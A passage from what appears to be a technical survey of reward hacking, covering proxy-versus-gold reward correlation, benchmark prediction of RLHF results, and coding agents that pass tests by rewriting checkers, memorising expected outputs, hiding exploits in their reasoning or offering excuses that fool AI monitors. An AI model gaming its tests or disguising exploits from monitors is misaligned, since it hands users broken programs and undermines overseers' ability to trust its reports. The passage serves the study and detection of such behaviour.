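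These curves show when optimisation becomes reward hacking by Definition 4.2. For best of $n$, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at $d=\alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance of the peak and four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at $e$ times the distance of the peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. In both cases, there is a long stretch after the peak where further optimisation lowers the gold score but the policy still beats the reference.

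If the proxy's only error were independent normal noise, the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline and the coefficient $\beta$ mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while $\beta$ decreased steadily as proxy size increased. The proxies therefore differed mostly in how soon and how steeply the gold score fell.

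A proxy's agreement with the true reward on ordinary responses gave some indication of how well it would withstand optimisation. Gao and colleagues held out 10% of the comparisons for testing, and suspected that two proxies with the same error on these would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. They called their evidence for this weak.

Laidlaw and colleagues used the same design to test their definition on language models. The proxy model has 70 million parameters and the gold model has 8 billion, according to Liu and colleagues, who reuse the setting. The two rewards were positively correlated over the reference model's responses. The table gives the median gold score over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

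| Policy | Median gold score | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Training on the proxy alone clearly led to reward hacking, lowering the gold score by over twelve times as much as the best penalty raised it. The chi-squared penalty beat the KL penalty by only 0.13, about half the standard deviation of the KL runs, so its greater consistency is the more convincing advantage. As in the simulator experiments, the researchers needed the gold scores to find the best penalty strengths.

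Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It did not raise the gold score a policy achieved at a given KL divergence, although they warn that this may depend on training settings. An unpenalised run stopped at its peak might therefore have done about as well as the KL-penalised runs in the table.

Liu and colleagues trained on the exact worst case in this setting, again choosing $r$ (here 0.4) by search instead of measuring it. The resulting policy had a higher worst-case return than the alternatives and a competitive true reward. One alternative, an ensemble that combines several reward models so that an error in one has less effect, raised the true reward only slightly above the reference model's.

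### Whether agreement predicts the outcome

Testing a predictor of reward hacking takes many reward models, although one proxy and one gold model can show that hacking happens. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much a policy's gold score rose when it was optimised against the proxy, as a share of the rise when it was optimised against the gold model directly.

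Accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this outcome for best of $n$ and 0.61 for PPO. Policies trained on equally accurate reward models could still perform very differently. When Wen and colleagues picked the most accurate proxy for PPO, the resulting policy had an average reciprocal rank of 0.52, roughly the value for a policy that always ranked second out of nine.

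The study also compared accuracy with other measures of agreement on newly sampled responses, including the Pearson correlation $r$ between proxy and gold scores. It is therefore one of the most direct tests of $r$ as a predictor.

| Measure of agreement | Rank correlation with outcome, best of $n$ | Rank correlation with outcome, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
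| Accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Pearson correlation, five responses per prompt | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The Pearson correlation was a useful predictor but hardly better than accuracy, and the differences were about as large as the uncertainty in the estimates. The test was also favourable because the proxies differed mainly in random label noise, while reward models from different developers can have different systematic faults, such as a preference for long answers.

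The choice of test pairs also affected how well accuracy predicted the outcome. Pairs contrasting middling responses with poor ones were the most informative for best of $n$, while pairs contrasting excellent responses with middling ones were the most informative for PPO. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO optimises harder, so errors among the best responses have more influence on the result. By contrast, $r$ mostly reflects agreement on ordinary responses.

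*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) similarly criticises comparing average proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide differences among the highest scores. It instead compares the two models' full score distributions. This shows whether the proxy gives too many high scores, but the distributions can match even if the models give their high scores to different responses.

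Best of $n$ requires no training, so it can be used to test many more published reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which test whether a reward model can identify the one correct response among four. The paper also used each of 113 reward models to select from 16 responses to problems in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other areas. The average benchmark score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with average performance on these tasks. This is strong evidence that the benchmark predicts performance under mild optimisation, since best of 16 has a KL divergence of at most 1.8.

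The result was different for PPO, which Malik and colleagues used to train a language model called Tulu with 17 of the reward models. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different lineage. For example, a reward model built on Llama Instruct was a poor choice for training Tulu, although both descend from the same base model. The researchers advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of using the published reward model directly.

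However, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each PPO run, so their results leave out any later decline. The plateau therefore shows that reasonably good reward models can lead to similar peak performance, but not whether they are equally safe to optimise for longer.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tried to measure that risk directly. They studied 14 reward models for mathematics, where a correct answer provides a true reward. For each one, they ran best of $n$ up to $n=1{,}024$ and fitted Gao and colleagues' curve to the true score, $f$, and the proxy score, $g$. Their *degree of overoptimisation* is the area between the curves relative to the area under the true one:

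$$\frac{\int_0^k|f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $k$ is the end of the range. This score tracked results well, explaining more than 70% of the variation in PPO performance. But it takes over 500,000 responses per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a cheap benchmark that would predict it. They tested 16 designs, including these:

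| Correct responses | Incorrect responses | Variation explained, gold model as true reward | Variation explained, correct answers as true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from a GPT-4 version without preference training | 2% | 3% |
| One written by a person | One from a randomly chosen model | 22% | 25% |
| The person's solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 72% | 82% |
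| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 88% | 94% |

The first row uses the design of RewardBench's mathematics section, where human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407. A reward model could therefore identify the correct answer by its length or style without checking the mathematics. Rewriting the human solutions removed much of this clue and more than tripled the explained variation. So a benchmark can fail to predict the outcome because it tests the wrong distinction, even if agreement on better-chosen responses would be informative.

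The degree of overoptimisation does not measure reward hacking, though, because independent normal noise in the proxy widens the area between the curves without making the true score fall. Kim and colleagues also found that the designs that best predicted overoptimisation were not the best predictors of PPO results. One design explained 83% of the variation in PPO performance, while another that tracked overoptimisation more closely explained only 74%. They interpret this as an instance of Goodhart's law, but the difference could easily be chance. With 14 reward models, a correlation that explains 74% of the variation has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.61 to 0.95.

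In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) fit a model that predicts the trained language model's performance from the reward model's results on tasks that take less compute than the training. These tasks cover both human preferences and answers that a program can check.

### Why an accurate reward model can lead to slow learning

Even a reward model that orders responses perfectly doesn't guarantee a good result from a limited amount of training. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely when its reward is above the policy's average and less likely when it is below. If all the likely responses have almost the same reward, the updates are tiny.

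Under exponential reweighting, the true reward initially increases at a rate equal to the covariance of the proxy and true rewards, $r\,\sigma_{\tilde R}\,\sigma_R$. Two proxies with the same $r$ can therefore increase the true reward at different rates if their standard deviations, $\sigma_{\tilde R}$, differ.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for policy gradient training, the family of algorithms that includes PPO. The paper defines *reward variance* as the variance of the proxy reward among the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The time needed to raise the average proxy or true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to this variance to the power $-1/3$. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold, other things being equal.

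They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that misranks almost every pair of responses. This can happen if the inaccurate model gives one good response a far higher reward than all the others. A third theorem shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy, because a reward model may clearly separate the likely responses of one policy but give nearly equal scores to those of another. This could explain some of the poor results that Malik and colleagues found for reward models of a different lineage than the policy.

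To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of *on-policy* comparisons, between responses from the model they were about to train, and *off-policy* comparisons, between responses from other models. They made a sixth reward model by shrinking the differences between the gold model's scores without changing the order of the scores. All the rewards were on a common scale.

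| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Each reward model was used to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. After one pass through the data, the increase in gold score had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The perfectly accurate compressed reward model led to much slower improvement than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes, training on one proxy worked better than training on the gold model.

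Razin and colleagues note that the negative correlations for accuracy depend on which reward models one includes, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. This set includes an artificial reward model with perfect accuracy and very low variance. On-policy accuracy and reward variance rank the other five identically, so we can't tell from those five which of the two matters. Off-policy accuracy ranks them in nearly the opposite order. Reward models with high accuracy off-policy but low accuracy on-policy gave poor results and tended to cause reward hacking, which supports measuring agreement on the reference policy's own responses, as $r$ does. Wen and colleagues found less support for this. When they measured accuracy on responses from the model they were training, it predicted results slightly better for PPO but worse for best of $n$.

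The on-policy accuracies are also low. If the rewards were jointly normal, these accuracies would correspond to $r$ between 0.27 and 0.48. At $r = 0.48$, Theorem 5.1 would guarantee an improvement for best of 4 but not for best of 16.

### Telling exploitation from slow learning

A low final score can mean that the policy exploited the proxy or that it barely learned from it. More training helps in the second case but makes the first worse. Developers can usually tell the two apart if they record more than the final score.

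| Evidence | Exploited proxy | Slow learning |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score during training | Rises strongly | Rises little |
| True score during training | Lags behind, and may fall below its starting level | Rises slowly |
| KL divergence from the starting model | Often large | Small |
| Best of $n$ with the same reward model | Gets worse at large $n$ | Can work well |

The last row holds because best of $n$ uses only the order of the scores, so compressing the differences between them does not change which response it selects. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method. This probably helps explain why accuracy benchmarks predict best-of-$n$ results better than PPO results.

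By these criteria, the unpenalised policy of Laidlaw and colleagues clearly exploited its proxy, because its score fell from 16.37 to 9.16, whereas slow learning would have left it near its starting score. Razin and colleagues' compressed gold model is a clear case of slow learning. In another of their experiments, they tested four reward models, of which the published model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and the lowest benchmark score. It produced the largest gains in proxy score, but these did not lead to higher gold scores.

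Other results are ambiguous. Wen and colleagues measure the share of the possible gold gain that was achieved, which is low in both cases. Its correlation with accuracy is therefore harder to interpret, since part of the unexplained variation may have nothing to do with hacking. Malik and colleagues' mismatched reward models could have failed in either way.

Longer training can reverse the ranking of reward models. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on high-variance proxies had higher gold scores early on than policies trained on the gold model itself, but with enough training their scores levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. A benchmark validated on short runs may therefore favour reward models that produce fast improvement and fail to detect those that fail later.

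### What a gold model can show

A gold model can score thousands of responses at every stage of training, which would be impractical with people, but it is still a proxy for human judgement. In the simulators, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward as an upper limit. They did not do the same with the gold reward for language models, because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too. The gold score is most trustworthy for policies that nobody has optimised against it, and even then only for responses that the gold model judges accurately.

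Whether overoptimisation appears can depend on which reward model researchers use as the gold model. When Wen and colleagues used one trained on unaltered labels, the gold score hardly fell as $n$ increased in best-of-$n$ sampling. When they used one trained with 15% of the labels flipped, the gold score fell for nearly every proxy, even though the proxies' accuracies were similar.

Errors that the proxy and gold model share are a more serious problem because they look like agreement. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to human judges. Suppose human judgement has a variance of 1, the gold model adds an independent error with a variance of 0.5, and the proxy copies this error and adds a second independent error with the same variance. The proxy's correlation is then 0.87 with the gold model but only 0.71 with human judgement.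 If these quantities are normally distributed, each unit of proxy reward gained by selection raises the gold score by 0.75 and human judgement by 0.5, on average.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. If a gold model had learned to do the same from similar data, a policy that apologised constantly would appear to improve on both scores.

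Gold models trained on human preferences also inherit the raters' mistakes. Gao and colleagues note that their design can't capture the difference between what raters choose and what they want. Human evaluation of the trained policy doesn't fully solve this problem. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that human approval then serves as both the training signal and the test. A response that misleads raters during training will probably mislead them again during evaluation.

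Researchers can test the gold model itself on tasks with checkable answers. In Kim and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the four benchmark designs in the table ranked in the same order whether the gold model or the correct answers were used, although the relationships were somewhat weaker throughout with the gold model. This supports using a gold model to compare proxies in mathematics. Open-ended writing and advice have no answer key, so people with the time and knowledge to judge an unusual response carefully need to confirm the gold model's score for it.

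## Exploits seen in language-model agents and what the correlation leaves out

Programming is easier to check than open-ended writing. A language model working as a *coding agent* writes files, runs programs and revises its work, and automatic tests usually grade the result. Passing the tests is the proxy reward, and producing a program that does what the user asked for is the true reward. The two normally agree, because the usual way to pass is to write a working program. Researchers can check whether the agent did so by running more tests that it never saw or can't tamper with.

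A coding agent can often access the files used to grade it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls exploits that use this access "environment-level" and distinguishes them from simpler ones, such as writing long answers to get a higher score from a reward model.

When both rewards are pass or fail, $r$ has a simple form. Suppose the reference policy solves a share $p$ of its tasks, passes a further share $h$ without solving them, and fails the rest. If every real solution passes, then

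$$r=\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p-h)}{(1-p)(p+h)}}$$

An agent that solves 30% of its tasks and exploits the tests on 1% has $r=0.98$.

### Similar correlations before training, opposite results after it

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where both the proxy and true rewards can be computed exactly. A model receives some numbers and must combine them into an expression that equals a target. One file states the puzzle and another checks the answer, and the model can rewrite either file to pass without solving the puzzle. Training rewarded passing the check, while the researchers scored each answer against the original puzzle.

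Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model. They kept every solution that passed, including the about 1.2% that passed by an exploit. They also repeated the procedure after removing the exploits. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

| Fine-tuning data | Exploit rate before reinforcement learning | Exploit rate afterwards | True reward afterwards |
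|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% exploits | Near 0 | 96% | At most 4% |
| Exploits removed | Near 0 | Near 0 | About 78% |

Both versions of the model almost never exploited the check at the start. As long as each solved a fair share of the puzzles and failed a fair share, $r$ was close to 1 for both. They then had the same training with the same rewards. The first version differed in having a tendency that, like action C in the earlier example, was too rare to affect $r$. Developers couldn't have used $r$, even measured perfectly, to tell which version was safe to train, but they could have found out by searching the fine-tuning data for exploits.

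The outcome also depended on the model. Of eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning, only two learned to exploit the check, and the other six got better at the puzzles. Llama3.1-8B didn't learn to exploit it even after fine-tuning on the contaminated data.

Exploit rates vary just as widely between tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, tried to exploit the scoring in 0.7% of runs on a suite of software tasks and about 30% of runs on a suite of AI research tasks. If o3 had solved 30% of the tasks in each suite and every exploit had passed, $r$ would have been 0.98 on the first suite and 0.53 on the second. METR suggests that o3 exploited the research tasks more because it could read the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder.

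*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models exploit tests. It changes the tests to contradict the written instructions, so any pass is an exploit. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks based on real software projects, but 2.9% of a set based on short programming problems. On another set of short problems, changing the wording of the prompt cut its pass rate from 92% to 1%, but made no significant difference to its scores on the ordinary versions. Developers who checked only the ordinary scores would have had no reason to prefer the safer prompt.

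METR found that instructions hardly reduced exploitation. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives some of METR's figures. On one task, o3 planned an exploit in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer likely intended. With 20 runs per prompt, that increase could easily be chance. METR's finding is compatible with the results on the impossible tasks, because the strictest prompt there gave the model an alternative to exploiting the tests by telling it to stop and explain what was wrong with them. GPT-5 also responded to that prompt much more than o3, which still exploited 33% of the tasks.

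### Exploits without a loss of true reward

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models on hard competition problems. The training reward came from test software with known weaknesses. For auditing, a strict evaluator ran each program separately and compared the outputs itself. In one experiment, where the prompt described the weaknesses, the ordinary pass rate rose in all four models while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Forbidding the exploits delayed and reduced them but didn't prevent them.

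The models solved almost none of the tasks to begin with, so their true reward could hardly fall. Definition 4.2 counts reward hacking only when true reward drops below the reference policy's, so it doesn't cover these exploits. The correlation $r$ is undefined if the reference policy never solves a task, because its true reward then doesn't vary, and hard to estimate if the policy solves very few.

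An exploit can also accompany a real improvement. Suppose the agent that solved 30% of its tasks and exploited 1% goes through training, and then solves 50% and exploits 40%. Its average true reward has risen, so this isn't reward hacking by the definition. But among programs that pass the tests, the share that work has fallen from 97% to 56%, so someone who uses the tests to decide which programs to install may well be worse off. In this case, measuring the correlation again after training would reveal the problem, because it has dropped from 0.98 to 0.33.

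Measuring the correlation again requires a trustworthy true reward. In a second experiment by Hu and colleagues, two of the models passed the strict evaluator on some tasks, but mostly with programs that contained memorised answers. The strict evaluator couldn't detect this because it used the same test cases as the ordinary one.

### Losses without an exploit

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) scored agents on separate visible and held-out tests for 30 large programming tasks, from a file parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them as a real user would. All the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code, for example, had nearly the same visible score under three search procedures, and its held-out score was 43 to 48 points lower.

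Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap", although they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the parts of a program worked separately but not together. On a database task, one such program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Khalifa and colleagues argue that passing visible tests and failing held-out ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking, because ordinary bugs have the same effect. I think they are right that the name is misleading, but the gap is still worth measuring because the user gets a broken program either way.

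The gap also doesn't mean that the true reward fell. The agents began with files that contained only placeholders, so even a program that passes 35% of the held-out tests is probably a large improvement.

In one case, the exploit had a clearly lower true score, measured by held-out tests, than an earlier solution from the same run. An agent asked to write a compiler stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The agent had earlier written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure chose the table because it had the higher visible score.

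Training can lower the true reward without many exploits. Khalifa and colleagues added a strict instruction not to modify the tests and then continued with reinforcement learning. Exploits stayed below 20%, but the true reward fell to zero. The model mostly failed by the proxy too, yet Definition 4.2 taken literally would count this as reward hacking. Requiring the proxy reward to have risen would exclude this case, but not a drop in true reward caused by ordinary bugs that the visible tests miss.

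### Why the definition leaves intent out

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition compares average outcomes, so applying it doesn't require deciding what a model was trying to do, which is often difficult. In one of METR's tasks, the agent repeatedly wrote code to read answer files that didn't exist. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that it might not be cheating. When METR asked o3 whether one of its exploits followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten, but on some other tasks it reliably judged that its exploits did follow the user's intention.

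Two careful evaluators could therefore read the same runs and report different exploit rates, but anyone with the held-out tests can check an average score. This difference is a good reason to define reward hacking by outcomes, especially when the definition has to support a theorem.

When both rewards are pass or fail and every real solution passes, the share of tasks that pass without a real solution equals the average proxy reward minus the average true reward. The theorem's lower bound on the average true reward therefore also gives an upper bound on that share. But the share includes attempts that pass despite accidental bugs, so developers who want to know whether a model has learned to exploit tests still need to examine its behaviour.

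### More capable agents

In the traffic simulator, only the larger networks found the on-ramp exploit. Evidence on whether more capable language-model agents also exploit more is mixed. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally exploited impossible tasks more often, although newer Claude models did so less than an older one. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark, found that more capable Anthropic reasoning models had lower exploit rates, but couldn't rule out that the exploits had moved to harder tasks. Zhao and colleagues measured smaller gaps for stronger models, but honest failures account for most of those gaps, so this may only mean that stronger models write better programs.

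Ability seems to be necessary but not sufficient for a model to exploit its tests. Hu and colleagues gave models five passing programs from different tasks as examples, all written by another agent that had learned to exploit the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then used an exploit in more than 70% of their own programs. Most of the open models almost never used one, perhaps because they couldn't. GPT-5.5 certainly could have, but it did so in 0.2% of its programs.

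These examples also show that $r$ can change without any training. A developer who measured it for Claude Opus 4.7 working alone would have learned little about the same model working from another agent's code. Replacing a model with a stronger one also requires a new measurement, and even that covers only exploits the new model already uses.

### Effects on other tasks

Training on one proxy can change behaviour on tasks that the proxy doesn't grade. After training models on number puzzles, Khalifa and colleagues tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that an AI judge labelled as exploits rose from 4% to 41% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another. The models had apparently learned something more general than a single exploit, since they mostly switched off the check on the puzzles but copied expected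 answers from the visible tests on HumanEval.

Learning to exploit tests may also make a model behave badly in ways unrelated to tests. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that scores on its misalignment evaluations rose at about the time models began to exploit their reward, and didn't rise in runs where models never learned to. Models trained with prompts that presented the exploits as acceptable scored very close to models that never exploited anything. The damage therefore seems to depend partly on how training presents the exploit.

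By contrast, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that a model learned several exploits and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments without becoming more broadly misaligned. It is therefore still unclear how often these wider effects occur. The correlation $r$ can't predict them because it is an average over the reference policy's behaviour on the original task.

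### How bad the loss is

The exploits METR observed were relatively benign because the programs usually failed in obvious ways. The same kind of exploit could do serious harm elsewhere without changing $r$, because $r$ ignores the scale of the true reward. Suppose an agent updates a program that would be worth 100 to its users without the agent. An update that works raises the value to 110. One that fails lowers it to 95 if the program is a game, or to 10 if it runs a hospital's records.

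The two reference points of Marklund and colleagues separate these cases. With $V^{\emptyset}$ for the value without an agent and $V^{\perp}$ for the "orthogonal" value, that of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, they call a performance $V$ *η-catastrophic*, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

$$V\le \eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

If the orthogonal value in the example is 0, an agent whose updates never work has an $\eta$ of 0.05 for the game and 0.9 for the hospital.

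To make "unrelated" precise, they use the probability distribution over courses of events that the shortest computer program can describe, chosen independently of people's preferences. They illustrate this with a player who has spent years building a city in Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. Very short programs can describe a world of random blocks or a world of empty air. The city would take a longer program to describe, and so would whatever the builder would hate most, so neither appears in those worlds. The orthogonal value therefore represents losing what people have built up, which is bad but far from the worst possible outcome.

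The orthogonal value is hard to compute outside such examples. Another limitation is that $V$ is an expected value, so an agent that has a 1% chance of destroying everything and otherwise changes nothing gets an $\eta$ of only 0.01, the same as an agent that reliably does slight damage. Developers who care about rare disasters would need to look at the whole distribution of outcomes.

### When maximising a proxy makes things worse

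In the philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks when maximising a proxy is harmful. The paper uses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the state of the world is a list of features, such as happiness and beauty. Every feature has a lowest possible level, and raising any of them uses up limited resources. The true utility can depend on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some.

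In this model, maximising the proxy drives every feature it omits to its lowest level. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, lowering it would free resources to spend on a feature the proxy includes, which would raise the proxy further.

This isn't always harmful, so the argument needs another condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed *Compactness*, which roughly means that nobody can keep trading one feature for another forever without either running out of resources or losing utility. Neth objects that this guarantees harm only if the omitted features can fall far enough, and that it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. The paper proposes two replacements:

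- **Minimal Balance:** in every best achievable state, at least one omitted feature is above its lowest level. Maximising the proxy then never gives the best outcome.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its lowest level now, and every achievable state in which it is at that level is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than they are now.

In Neth's example, true utility is happiness ($x$) plus beauty ($y$), the proxy is happiness alone, and the two features must satisfy $2^x+2^y\le20$. The highest possible true utility is 6.64, with equal amounts of each. Maximising the proxy gives a happiness of 4.25 and no beauty.

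| Present happiness and beauty | True utility now | After maximising the proxy | Loss compared with now | Loss compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 4.25 | 1.75 | 2.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4.25 | −0.25 | 2.4 |

Minimal Balance holds in both rows, but Actual Balance holds only in the first. The loss compared with now follows Definition 4.2, with the present state replacing the reference policy. The loss compared with the best is the regret.

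The theorem does not depend on correlation. Even if true utility depended only on an omitted feature that usually accompanies the one in the proxy, maximising the proxy would still drive the omitted feature to its minimum. Neth concludes that correlations are fragile under optimisation and offers this to explain why they disappear.

The compiler that looked up its answers fits this account well, because the visible tests left out every other program a user might want to compile. But the theorem describes only the final result of optimisation, and it assumes that each feature takes extra resources. That assumption is often false in programming, where code that handles the tested cases properly usually handles many untested ones without extra work. Writing such code may also be the easiest way to pass the tests. This could help explain why six of the eight models in the puzzle experiment improved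 without learning the exploit.

Neth's most practical suggestion is to stop optimising when things get worse, which requires someone to notice.

### Detecting exploits from behaviour

Developers can notice exploits by examining what the trained agent did. Hu and colleagues confirm an exploit only if the code contains a known trick and the program passes the ordinary tests but fails the strict ones. They check both the code and the test scores because a trick in the code might never have run, and a program can fail the strict tests for other reasons. This method gives few false alarms but finds only known tricks.

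Other detectors are more general. The table includes a test of GPT-5.2 that Zhao and colleagues cite.

| Detector | Tested on | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| AI monitors (Zhong and colleagues) | Short programming problems | Caught 86–89% of exploits |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as monitor (Zhong and colleagues) | Larger software projects | Caught 42–50% |
| Claude Opus 4 as monitor (Zhong and colleagues) | Larger software projects | Caught 57–65% |
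| GPT-5.2 (cited by Zhao and colleagues) | 517 recorded runs with 54 kinds of exploit | Detected 63% |
| Six statistical detectors (Shihab) | Simulated environments, labelled by experts | Caught 82%; 78% of flags were correct |

The monitors missed some exploits because the agent gave a plausible excuse, in one case that it was preserving compatibility with older software. Reading the agent's reasoning doesn't always reveal exploits either. Hu and colleagues found that the reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of the exploits in two of their models and nearly all of them in the other two.

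One of Shihab's detectors flags a drop of more than 0.5 in the correlation between proxy and true reward during training. It measures this correlation on the trained policy's own behaviour, which is more informative than $r$. But the detector needs the true reward throughout training, and anyone who has that can check directly whether the true reward is falling.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common exploits are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of exploits and wrongly flags 1% of honest runs. If 30% of runs contain an exploit, as in the AI research tasks, 97% of its flags are correct. If 0.7% of runs contain one, as in the software tasks, only 36% of its flags are correct. METR found that its methods produced so many false alarms that people had to review every flagged run. When METR compared two methods on the same runs, the methods found five exploits in total,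 but both methods caught only two of the five.

METR warns that penalising a model in training whenever a detector flags an exploit also rewards exploits the detector can't see, and suggests using detections to repair the scoring function instead. In the puzzle experiment, penalties reduced exploits during training, let the true reward recover, and lowered one model's exploit rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. However, every exploit in the puzzles involved altering a file, so a simple comparison of the files could catch them all. The monitors in the table miss between a tenth and more than half of the exploits, so a model trained with penalties based on them could still learn from many undetected exploits.
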